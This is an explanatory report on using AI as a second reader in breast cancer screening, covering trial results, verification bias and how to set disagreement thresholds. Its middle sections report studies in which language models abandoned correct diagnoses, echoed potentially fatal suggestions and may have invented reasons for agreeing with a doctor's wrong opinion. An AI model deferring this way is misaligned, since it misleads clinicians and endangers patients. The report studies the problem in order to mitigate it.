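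An AI system can also learn to defer during training, because labels based on radiologists' decisions teach it to miss what the radiologists miss. Retraining on arbitrators' decisions could make this worse. The London arbitrators overruled Google's AI system on 93 women it had flagged who did have cancer. A developer who treated every overruled flag as a false alarm would teach the next version to clear women like these.

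Finally, a programme may make the operating point stricter because staff dislike the AI system's objections. There can be good reasons for a stricter setting, such as a shortage of arbitrators. But if a manager raises the threshold until the complaints stop, the system will object mainly when staff are already inclined to agree. The London readers complained about flags for harmless calcium deposits. They may be right, but calcium deposits are also a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, so a developer should check which cancers the system would miss before suppressing those flags.

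An image classifier that never receives the human's answer can't copy it, but it can still have the other two problems. Blinding would not fix a system that learned from radiologists' mistakes. Fixing it requires labels based on biopsies and on cancers found later, and a threshold chosen by its effect on patients. A language model that reads clinical notes can have all three problems, and researchers have mostly studied what happens when it sees the doctor's answer.

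### What language models do with a doctor's wrong opinion

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight language models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions in total, counting different settings for how much a model reasons before it answers. Each version first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then saw the same case with a doctor's opinion and an instruction to do its own analysis.

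When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, all 21 versions included it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. These gains partly reflect copying, since a model could improve its score by repeating the doctor's list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the average rate fell by 5.4 points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

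The models also repeated doctors' bad advice about what to do next. Independent clinicians had rated some of the suggested steps as potentially fatal. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of those steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

In another part of the study, a doctor argued for a different diagnosis after the model had chosen one. In some cases the doctor's diagnosis was correct, and in others the doctor gave plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis when the model had been right. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study. The last two apply those rates to 100 invented disagreements, where the AI is right in 50 and the doctor in the other 50.

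| Model | Gave up a right diagnosis | Gave up a wrong diagnosis | Right objections left (of 50) | Wrong objections left (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 75% | 94% | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 46% | 86% | 27 | 7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 6–7% | 26–28% | 47 | 36–37 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 7% | 12% | 47 | 44 |

GPT-4o is almost useless as a checker under these conditions, because it ends up agreeing with the doctor whether or not the doctor is right. The reasoning version of GPT-5 keeps nearly all of its correct objections but also most of its incorrect ones. An arbitrator would still have more than 80 disputes to settle, and the AI would be right in 56% of them, hardly better than the 50% at the start.

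GPT-5 without reasoning gives way much more often, but the objections it keeps are more informative. An arbitrator would see only 34 disputes, and the AI would be right in about 80% of them. However, it also drops 23 correct objections before anyone reviews them. None of these versions came close to giving up its wrong answers while keeping its right ones, as a good checker would.

Whether the doctor gave reasons also mattered, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis in 46% of cases when the doctor gave reasons for a wrong one, and in 17% when the doctor merely asserted it. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 43% with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine reasons critically but take a bare assertion as an expert's judgement, although they did not test this.

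### Sycophancy about medical images

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) measured it with 200 cases about the mouth and jaw, half of which included an image. Five models each saw every case three times, in separate sessions. The first prompt was neutral, the second said that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a particular wrong diagnosis, and the third said that a specialist radiologist considered the finding consistent with that diagnosis.

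Average accuracy was 58.8% with the neutral prompt and 35.5% when the wrong diagnosis supposedly came from a radiologist. The odds that a model would adopt the wrong diagnosis were almost three times as high when it was attributed to a radiologist as with the vaguer hint. ChatGPT-5.3 replaced 52% of its correct answers with the radiologist's wrong one. Whether the case included an image made no clear overall difference.

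The models' confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. With the neutral prompt, they reported slightly more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, but that difference disappeared when the prompt included the radiologist's opinion. The researchers left the models' extra reasoning features off, so the same models might have resisted the radiologist's opinion better with them on.

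Some models that were already wrong switched to the radiologist's wrong diagnosis. ChatGPT did this in 44% of the cases it had got wrong. The switch doesn't lower its accuracy, but in a second reader it removes a disagreement that might have led somebody to look at the case again.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 24 older models on 2,122 medical images in *EchoBench* and found higher rates. They added a wrong opinion from a patient, medical student or physician to each question and counted how often the model chose the suggested answer. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59% for GPT-4.1 and above 95% for some models built specifically for medicine.

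These percentages do not show how many right answers the models gave up, because a model may have chosen the same wrong option without prompting. For GPT-4.1, however, a minimum can be calculated. It was wrong on 34% of the images when given no misleading opinion. Even if it would have picked the user's option on all of those images, the other 25 percentage points must have come from images it originally got right, so it gave up at least 38% of its right answers. Ordinary conversations would probably mislead it less often, because the researchers kept only the prompts that had been effective at misleading models in early trials.

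Sycophancy rates depend heavily on the test. Geduk and colleagues cite one study with an overall rate of 7.1% and another with a rate of 58%. A model can also give way to a patient's false belief, even about a disease that doesn't exist. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient claimed to have "Vorliera syndrome", which the researchers had invented. The model Gemma-3-27B had ranked the correct diagnosis first but replaced it with the invented one in a single turn.

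### A trial of first and second opinions

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI goes first. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group wrote their answers first, then pasted them into the AI along with the case. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently and then compare its answers with the doctor's.

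Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using only ordinary resources such as medical databases. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

One possible reason is that seeing the doctor's answers influenced the AI's own lists. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it went first and 48% when it had already seen the doctor's answers, despite the instruction to reason independently. For next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%.

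Overlap may be reasonable, since the doctor may have suggested sensible diagnoses that the AI had not considered. But the AI's list had only five places, so every diagnosis it took from the doctor left one fewer for something the doctor had missed. The AI's second opinion was still useful, as scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after doctors saw it and fell in 12.

### A blinded judgement, then an informed one

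The obvious remedy is for the AI to give its answer before it sees the human's. Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* explains that examiners start with the evidence and only later see information that might bias them. The FBI moved towards this approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an error that happened partly because its examiners had reasoned backwards from his prints.

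In some firearms cases at the Houston Forensic Science Center, the second examiner can't see the first one's notes or conclusions, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. When both have finished, a manager records their conclusions before they discuss the case, so neither can later hide an initial disagreement.

A language model can abandon a correct answer under pressure even if it answers first. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o chose its diagnoses first but still abandoned 97% of the correct ones when a doctor argued against them. The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues had the opposite problem and changed few answers after seeing the AI's. For a model that gives way easily, the software has to store the first answer where the later conversation can't alter it.

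A serious objection is that the human's notes contain useful information. A woman may have a scar from an operation, or have felt a lump that isn't visible on the mammogram. Earlier mammograms also often gave the Scottish reviewers good reason to dismiss a flag. An AI system that never gets such information will keep flagging things that a person can dismiss in seconds.

The programme can deal with this by asking the AI for two judgements. The AI first judges the case without the radiologist's notes, and the software records its answer. The AI then reads the notes and judges the case again, and the software records any change and the reason given. If the AI withdraws a flag because an earlier mammogram shows the same harmless shadow, it has used new evidence. If it has learned only that the radiologist cleared the woman, it has probably deferred to the radiologist.

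When an AI changes its answer to match the human's, its stated reason can't settle whether facts or the human's opinion changed it, because a language model may invent a respectable reason for agreeing. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites research in which reasoning models sometimes rationalised a user's false belief. It is safer to show the AI the facts and the human's opinion separately. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a version of sequential unmasking that orders information by how relevant, objective and biasing it is. In breast screening, the AI could see earlier mammograms and the woman's history before it sees the radiologist's decision. If its answer changes only at the last step, the change can't have come from new facts about the woman. Notes that mix facts with opinions, such as "lump in the left breast, probably a cyst", would need to be separated first.

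The programme also has to decide whether the AI's blinded or informed judgement can send a case to arbitration. If only the informed judgement counts, the AI could defer to the human and drop disputes before anybody sees them. But relying only on the blinded judgement would waste arbitrators' time on questions already resolved by an earlier image. A reasonable compromise is to drop a dispute when the AI changes its answer after seeing new facts, but to keep it when the AI changes its answer only after seeing the human's conclusion.

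None of these studies tested the whole procedure with an AI system. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's independent answer first, but they tested simpler remedies, such as adding a statement that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. When GPT-5 without reasoning saw a misleading opinion, the share of its lists containing the correct diagnosis fell from 75.5% to 65.1%. Adding the statement recovered the loss and preserved the benefit of good opinions. But a confident doctor who is wrong won't volunteer such a statement, so the software would have to add it every time.

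The researchers also ran each model 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that models repeated from 32% to 5%, while keeping 73% of the doctors' helpful ones. This method can remove occasional lapses, but it does little for a model that gives way in almost every run. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal suggestions.

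### Objecting without overruling

An AI system can maintain its objections without taking decisions away from doctors, though some developers may worry that it will. It can tell a doctor that she is probably wrong, but the doctor or the arbitrator still decides, and the objection stays on the record.

The system in the trial by Everett and colleagues worked roughly this way. Its summary listed each possible diagnosis, showed whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and gave the evidence for and against it. The doctor could question the AI and then keep or change the original answer. In breast screening, the London arbitrators saw only a box on the image. A full objection would include the place the AI marked, the AI's score, the type of abnormality and any difference between the AI's blinded and informed judgements.

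The AI's answer can differ from the doctor's without the system showing it. In about 10% of the cases in which the doctor answered first, the system in the trial left out the comparison meant to show where the two disagreed. A programme could prevent this by having ordinary software compare the two recorded answers and display every difference, whether or not the language model mentions it.

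## How to measure whether disagreement was worth having

Several measures can help a programme judge whether its readers' disagreements were worth having, but they don't always favour the same AI system.

### Six measures, from weakest to strongest

The table compares two hypothetical AI systems, each replacing one of the two human readers in screening 100,000 women. "Extra" means compared with two human readers screening 100,000 similar women.

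| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 8% | 5% |
| Share of disputes that end in a recall | 10% | 20% |
| Disputes per cancer found | 40 | 50 |
| Extra cancers found | 60 | 40 |
| Extra arbitrations per extra cancer | 67 | 25 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | 2 | 5 |
| Interval cancers avoided | 10 | 25 |

A manager could defend either system by citing the row that favors it. The rows are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, and each can leave something out.

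The disagreement rate is the weakest, since even an AI system that flagged women at random would have a high one.

The share of flags that arbitrators uphold at least includes a human judgement of each case, but it depends on the arbitrators as much as on the AI system. In Stockholm, a lone radiologist's flags would have scored higher on this measure than the AI system's, even though the AI system's flags led to more cancers being found. A programme could also raise this share by making the AI system so strict that it flags only obvious cases.

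The number of cancers found per dispute is the first measure that accounts for which women had cancer. It leaves out cancers that were flagged but then dismissed, and healthy women who avoided a recall because the AI system disagreed with a human's flag. It also credits the AI system with cancers that the human reader it replaced would have flagged too.

Counting only extra cancers removes that last problem, but it requires a comparison with ordinary double reading, and the resulting ratio is unreliable when the difference in cancers found is small. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, the AI arm needed 1,834 more arbitrations than the human arm and found nine more cancers, or one extra cancer for every 204 extra arbitrations. Those nine could easily be due to chance, so the true ratio could be far better, or there may have been no extra cancers.

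A fall in interval cancers is stronger evidence. These cancers caused symptoms soon after a normal result, so finding them at the screen would at least have brought forward a diagnosis the woman was going to get anyway. But even a perfect reader couldn't prevent most of them, because most leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. This measure also doesn't count the benefit of finding a cancer that would otherwise have grown unnoticed until the next screen.

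The most important outcome is the harm that disagreement prevents, through fewer deaths and less severe treatment, minus the harm it causes through unnecessary tests and operations. None of the studies of AI readers has measured this.

### Why a correct objection can look like a false alarm

Verification bias affects most of these measures. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the examination that would show whether the result was right. In breast screening, the arbitrators' decision determines who gets a biopsy.

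Suppose an AI system flags 400 women whom the first reader cleared, and 20 of them have cancer. The arbitrators recall 40 of the women, and further tests find cancer in eight. They dismiss the other 360 flags, and those women get a normal result. Twelve of them have cancer, but nobody knows this because they don't have biopsies.

The programme's records now show eight correct flags and 392 false alarms. The AI system appears to be right 2% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The arbitrators appear to have made no mistakes with the women who had cancer, when in fact they dismissed 12 of the 20.

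Over the next three years, four of the 12 women find a lump and see a doctor, and the next screen finds cancer in another six. The records now show 18 correct flags. The flags for the other two women will count as false alarms until someone finds their cancers.

The same bias favours human readers when researchers test an AI system on old mammograms. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* explains that women whom radiologists recalled were more likely to get a cancer diagnosis than women they cleared, whatever the AI system had found. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis with cancers found at the next screen or later, which they thought might give a more accurate result.

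### Finding out about the dismissed flags

The simplest remedy is to wait until every woman has had her next screen, which takes about two years in Sweden and three in England. Researchers also need a link to a cancer registry, because local records can be incomplete. At both London centres, the screening database held fewer interval cancers than national records indicated, so Warren and colleagues had to add cases from other years.

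Waiting can also give the AI system too much credit, since some women develop a new cancer after the screen. At the Norwegian background rate of about 0.5% per screening round, about two of the 360 dismissed women in the example would get a diagnosis even if the AI system had picked them at random. Researchers can subtract these and check whether each cancer appeared where the AI system had put its mark.

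A quicker remedy is to examine a random sample of the women whose flags the arbitrators dismissed. *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional*, a Swiss study of cervical screening, used a similar method. Women had two tests, and doctors took biopsies from 77% of those with at least one positive result and from 502 of the 12,508 who were negative on both. In the simplest correction, each of those 502 represents about 25 women, so one hidden case among them implies about 25 among all 12,508. The sample should be random because this works only if the women examined are typical of the rest.

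Such corrections can change the results considerably. *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing in a Cervical Cancer* reports that in an Indian screening programme, correcting for verification bias lowered the sensitivity of every test and raised its specificity. Sensitivity falls because the sample reveals disease that all the tests missed, and specificity rises because the uncorrected figures leave out most of the healthy women who tested negative.

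A breast programme couldn't copy the Swiss method exactly, because a doctor needs a visible lesion to biopsy. It could instead offer magnetic resonance imaging to a random sample of women whose AI-only flags the arbitrators had dismissed. If it scanned 500 women and found cancer in about 15, or 3%, the true share would probably be between 2% and 5%. It should also scan some unflagged women for comparison, since a more sensitive scan will find a few cancers in any group. The women would have to agree to a test that the arbitrators had thought unnecessary, and some would worry about it.

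Researchers who only want to compare two readers don't always need to examine the women both cleared. If one reader flags 90 cancers and the other flags 75 among the same women, the first is 1.2 times as sensitive, however many cancers both missed. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used this kind of comparison. But the method requires follow-up tests for everyone either reader flagged, which arbitration is meant to avoid.

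### What each kind of study can show

The cheapest design is a retrospective replay, in which researchers run an AI system on old mammograms and compare its flags with the human readers' decisions. They can try many operating points, and they already know which women later had cancer. But they have to simulate the arbitration, and Elhakim and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't account for how AI may change radiologists' decisions.

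In a reader study, people respond to real AI output on cases with known answers. Researchers can randomly choose who sees the output, which makes the design useful for studying deference and automation bias. It is less useful for predicting what happens in a clinic, where cancers are rare and decisions have consequences. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI systems clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies but did only about as well as them when compared with their decisions from ordinary screening. The London study combined a replay with a reader study.

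In a paired study, every reader examines every woman's mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD in Stockholm had this design, so its researchers could see which cancers only the AI system had flagged and which only a radiologist had. Paired studies are also efficient, because differences between groups of women can't distort the comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in ScreenTrustCAD an AI system and one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.09. For MASAI, which assigned each woman to one of two groups, the review gives a figure of 1.29, with a range of 1.09 to 1.51. MASAI had almost twice as many women, but its range was more than four times as wide.

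A paired study can't show whether one way of reading prevents more interval cancers or deaths than another, because every woman gets the benefit of all the readers. If the AI system alone flags a woman's cancer and the discussion upholds the flag, doctors treat her, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

A randomised trial screens each group in only one way, so it measures the effect of the whole workflow, including any changes in how carefully people read, how many readings each woman gets and what arbitrators know. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from disagreements unless disagreements are the only difference between the groups.

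Researchers could isolate the effect of disagreement by randomising which disagreements arbitrators see. Two people would read every mammogram as usual while an AI system read it in the background. Arbitrators would see a random half of the flags raised only by the AI system and decide whether to recall those women. The other flags would stay hidden, and those women would get the ordinary result of double reading. The two groups would differ only in whether arbitrators saw the flag, so any difference in later cancers would be due to that. The trial in Leeds comes closest to this design, but it is too small to measure the effect on cancers.

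Combining results from these designs can be misleading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study into a single estimate but advised readers not to use it, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

### The MASAI trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, the largest completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. The AI system gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 7% with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but were told to switch on the system's marks only at the end of each reading. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without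 AI.

The table combines their results with the two-year follow-up by Gommers and colleagues. The interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
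| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, with 83 more recalls and 65 more consensus meetings. That is about one extra recall per extra cancer, far better than the added readers in Hungary, Scotland and Germany achieved in live use. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings.

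The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer per 1,000 women, but the difference was not statistically significant and is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial met its main goal, which was to show that AI did not make interval cancers much more common. A similar trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a real fall of 12%.

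Even so, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, Topol argues that all mammogram readings should now include AI, and that it might be unethical to enrol more women in a control group without it. He thinks the interval cancer results point clearly enough towards better survival. His case is strongest for the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram. MASAI does give good reasons to use AI as the Swedish clinics did.

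It gives little guidance on a second reader's objections, however, because most women in the AI group had no second reader. Hernström and colleagues say they wanted the scores to influence the radiologists, making them less ready to recall low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. The radiologists could have found the extra cancers because of that alertness, the marks or both.

One part of the trial does resemble a disagreement. The AI system gave 655 women an extra-high score. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39%. What later happened to the other 400 or so women would be better evidence about the value of the system's objections than the trial's overall result.

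### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for the rest of a woman's life. The biopsy correctly shows cancer, but she gets treatment she didn't need. Doctors can't tell which women are overdiagnosed, so researchers have to estimate the number from whole groups.

Researchers can look for overdiagnosis by comparing a screened group with an unscreened one over many years. Screening brings some diagnoses forward, so the screened group has more diagnosed cancers at first. If all of those cancers would have come to light eventually, the other group should catch up. Any lasting excess suggests overdiagnosis. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis Using Long-Term Follow-Up* applied this method to 15 years of data from a trial that had invited 189,386 men to a single round of prostate screening.

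After two years, MASAI had 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, a difference of 65. Since AI doesn't cause cancer, the extra cases, apart from chance, must be cancers that the standard group also has but nobody has found yet. Some of them may never cause symptoms. Later screening rounds could show how many, but only if the standard group continues without AI. If both groups get AI at the next screen, it will find the harmless cancers in the standard group too, and the gap could close even if all 65 were overdiagnosed.

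The types of cancer found can help us judge whether the extra detections were useful. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. None of the extra cases of ductal carcinoma in situ were low-grade, the kind least likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the other group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers had the lowest grade, so they were probably growing slowly.

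*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the detection of extra cancers as a benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Detecting many of them probably was a benefit, but an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually also be small and confined to the breast. A stronger argument is that the AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43, compared with 59), though Gommers and colleagues present this as a description rather than a formal test. None of the trial's three analyses was designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

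Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity. Suppose AI had found 76 additional, harmless cancers in the standard group and prevented no interval cancers. Screening would have found 338 of the group's 431 cancers, and sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% without helping any of the women. That rise is more than two thirds of the improvement in MASAI. There is no reason to think all the extra cancers in the trial were harmless, but the calculation shows why a rise in sensitivity is not enough evidence of benefit without a fall in interval cancers.

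### What EDITH can settle

A 2021 review for the UK National Screening Committee found too little good evidence to recommend AI for reading mammograms. EDITH, the British trial meant to help fill that gap, began recruiting in November 2026. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), the trial has £10 million in funding and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. The planned total of 660,000 would put about 220,000 women in each of the trial's three groups.

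Each centre uses all three methods: two human readers, an AI second reader and AI triage. According to its ISRCTN registry entry, the trial randomly assigns the method a clinic uses on a given day and the approved AI system a centre gets.

The organisers hope that each AI method will find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than two human readers do, while adding no more than two recalls per 1,000. In a group of 220,000 women, that would be at least 220 extra cancers found and at most 440 extra recalls.

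Earlier results suggest that it will be hard to meet both goals. In London, replacing the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 and lowered recalls. The same result in EDITH would meet the limit on recalls but miss the target for cancers. The added reader in Scotland found one extra cancer per 1,000 but led to five extra recalls. But EDITH's readers will have much longer than the London arbitrators did to get used to the AI systems, and may use them better.

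The comparison between the first two groups is the best test yet of an AI second reader. In both groups, one person reads the images first and people settle any disputes. The trial will also record the arbitration rate, so the researchers can calculate how many extra arbitrations it takes to find each extra cancer. They will count women whose images the AI system can't read as part of the AI groups, although two people will read those images. This makes the result realistic for a whole programme, but slightly understates the AI system's effect for the women whose images it can read.

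The main analysis will come before the researchers have data on interval cancers, so it can't show how many of any extra cancers were overdiagnosed. A later analysis will include at least three years of follow-up. At the usual English rate of about 3 per 1,000, each group should have about 660 interval cancers. Ignoring the effect of randomising by clinic day, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 15%. If the true fall is 12%, as MASAI suggests, the chance is about 60%.

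EDITH also isn't designed to find the best disagreement rate. If a centre with a looser threshold finds more cancers, the reason could be its threshold, its AI system or its staff. The researchers could isolate the threshold's effect by randomly assigning clinic days to a strict or loose threshold, but the registry entry doesn't mention such a comparison.

### Monitoring in routine use

A good trial result doesn't guarantee that an AI reader will keep working well. EDITH's organisers plan to develop a way of monitoring AI systems after a national introduction. A programme that uses an AI second reader should at least record both readers' original decisions, the arbitrators' decision and the eventual diagnosis, and analyse AI-only and human-only flags separately. Otherwise, better results for AI-only flags could hide worse results for human-only flags. For AI-only flags, the programme should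 count the cancers they helped detect and the cancers the arbitrators dismissed. For human-only flags, it should count the healthy women who avoided a recall and the women with cancer it sent home because the AI system had cleared them.

An AI reader finds too few extra cancers for their number to show quickly that it has become worse. Suppose a centre screens 20,000 women a year and adds an AI reader that performs as the Hungarian one did in live use. The centre would have about 1,480 AI-only flags a year and find about 14 extra cancers, but chance alone could easily make that number eight one year and 20 the next. The centre might not notice for a year or more that the AI reader had become much worse. The number of flags is far more stable. It would average about 123 a month, so a rise to 150 would stand out within a month or two. The centre should therefore investigate any sudden change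 in the disagreement rate, even though the rate is a poor measure of whether disagreement is worth having.

A new version of the AI system may change how often it disagrees with the human. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45% with both versions. A company could truthfully advertise the new version as more accurate. As a second reader, it would probably contradict radiologists less often when they had correctly flagged a cancer, but it wouldn't catch more of the cancers they had missed.

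An AI system's performance can also depend on the X-ray machine. Warren and colleagues cite research in which a manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI system's performance, and recommend checking results for each make of machine. Siemens machines make up 16% of the machines in the English programme, but only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system came from them. In the London study, the AI arm was less sensitive than the human arm on Siemens images, but with only 35 cancers, the difference could be due to chance.

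Test cases with known answers can reveal some problems without waiting for new cancers to appear. Before installing an update, a programme could run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, including some in which radiologists had missed interval cancers, and list every case on which the versions differ. This test would not detect a problem with a new X-ray machine, because the stored images came from the old ones.

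The programme could also slip a few old cases into the arbitrators' work, such as cancers that an AI system had marked correctly and earlier arbitrators had dismissed. The results would show how often the current arbitrators make the same mistake, and the arbitrators could learn the right answer the same day instead of years later. After the London study, Warren and colleagues suggested that such feedback might help readers judge when to trust the AI system. The test cases would have to look like ordinary ones, and the software would have to prevent recalls based on old images. Test cases should also be rare, since arbitrators who expect many hidden cancers may recall more healthy women.

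## How to set the rate of disagreement

It is better to work out, for each woman screened, whether an objection from the AI system would probably do more good than harm, and to accept whatever disagreement rate results, than to choose a rate first and adjust the system to produce it.

### Objecting to a case the human cleared

Suppose the first reader has cleared a woman, and an objection from the AI system would send her case to arbitration. Whether the AI should object depends on six quantities:

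- p is the chance that she has cancer, given the reader's clearance and the AI's score.
- a is the chance that the arbitrator upholds the flag if she has cancer.
- r is the chance that the arbitrator upholds the flag if she is healthy.
- B is the benefit of detecting a cancer.
- K is the harm of a false recall.
- C is the cost of an arbitration.

Without an objection, she gets a normal result. With one, the programme always pays C. It gains B if she has cancer and the arbitrator recalls her, which has a probability of p × a. It loses K if she is healthy and the arbitrator recalls her anyway, which has a probability of (1 − p) × r. Objecting is worthwhile if:

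p × a × B − (1 − p) × r × K − C > 0

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the threshold:

p > (C + rK) / (aB + rK)

As an illustration, suppose C = 1, K = 20, B = 200 and r = 0.05, so that detecting a cancer is worth 200 arbitrations and a false recall is as bad as 20. If arbitrators uphold 80% of correct flags, the threshold is 2/161, or about 1.2%. If they uphold only 30%, which is closer to the share the London arbitrators upheld for cancers that appeared later, the threshold is 2/61, or about 3.3%.

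The disagreement rate then depends on how many women are above the threshold. The table uses invented figures for the 9,600 women the reader cleared in the earlier example, 16 of whom have cancer. The last two columns show the net value of objecting to everyone in the group.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | Chance of cancer | Value if a = 0.8 | Value if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40 | 4 | 10% | 564 | 164 |
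| High | 100 | 4 | 4% | 444 | 44 |
| Raised | 200 | 4 | 2% | 244 | −156 |
| Slightly raised | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | −478 | −678 |
| Low | 8,860 | 2 | 0.02% | −17,398 | −17,598 |

The AI should object to 340 clearances with the better arbitrators, for a total value of 1,252, but to only 140 with the worse ones, for a value of 208.

The second reader should therefore object less often when arbitrators dismiss correct flags. But the stricter threshold recovers only 156 units, while better arbitration would add more than 1,000. Even if raising a from 0.3 to 0.8 doubled the cost of every arbitration, the 340 objections would still be worth 912 units.

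A programme also has to look separately at the extra cases that a looser threshold brings in, because the average can hide their effect. In the live results from Ng and colleagues in Hungary, the 1,186 AI-only flags at the setting the clinics used were worth 274 in the same units, so they seem worthwhile. But the 457 flags at the stricter setting would have been worth 1,263. The other 729 flags found one more cancer, but arbitrating them took away 729 units and their 23 false recalls took away another 460.

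### Challenging a recall

When the reader has flagged a woman, the AI can challenge the recall. Let q be the chance that she has cancer, given the reader's flag and the AI's score. Let d be the chance that the arbitrator cancels the recall if she is healthy, and m the chance that the arbitrator cancels it if she has cancer. A challenge costs C, saves K when it spares a healthy woman, and loses B when it leads to a missed cancer. It is worthwhile if:

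q < (dK − C) / (dK + mB)

Suppose d is 0.75, roughly the share of human-only flags that the German consensus conference cleared. If arbitrators wrongly cancel 5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the AI should challenge any recall with a chance of cancer below 56%. If they wrongly cancel 30%, the threshold falls to 19%.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* describes a Dutch programme in which 19.8% of recalled women had cancer. At that rate, most recalls would be worth reviewing if the arbitrators were careful, which supports the practice of the British centres that arbitrate every recall. The AI should challenge only recalls that look less suspicious than average if the arbitrators are careless.

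The two directions need separate thresholds because the same AI score implies a different chance of cancer after a clearance than after a flag. In the earlier example, 16 of 9,600 cleared women and 64 of 400 flagged women had cancer. A score that is ten times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women would raise the chance of cancer to 1.6% for a cleared woman and 66% for a flagged one.

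With good arbitration of AI-only flags (a = 0.8), the AI should object to a clearance if the score is at least 7.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. With careless arbitration of recalls (m = 0.3), it should object to a recall only if the score is less than 1.2 times as common. For scores in between, it should accept the reader's decision either way. An AI with a single operating point has no such range, so it disagrees with every clearance that scores above that point and every recall that scores below it.

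### Simpler ways to choose a threshold

Programmes usually set the threshold by a simpler method, such as making the AI behave like the reader it replaces. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes a British test in which one operating point matched the average specificity of human second readers. This keeps the number of flags familiar, so staff can handle them and easily notice a sudden change.

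An AI that flags healthy women as often as human readers do can still disagree with the first reader at a different rate. In Denmark, arbitrations rose by 38% even though the AI flagged no more women than the readers it replaced. Matching the human disagreement rate instead would carry over the effects of arbitrary local practices, such as whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision.

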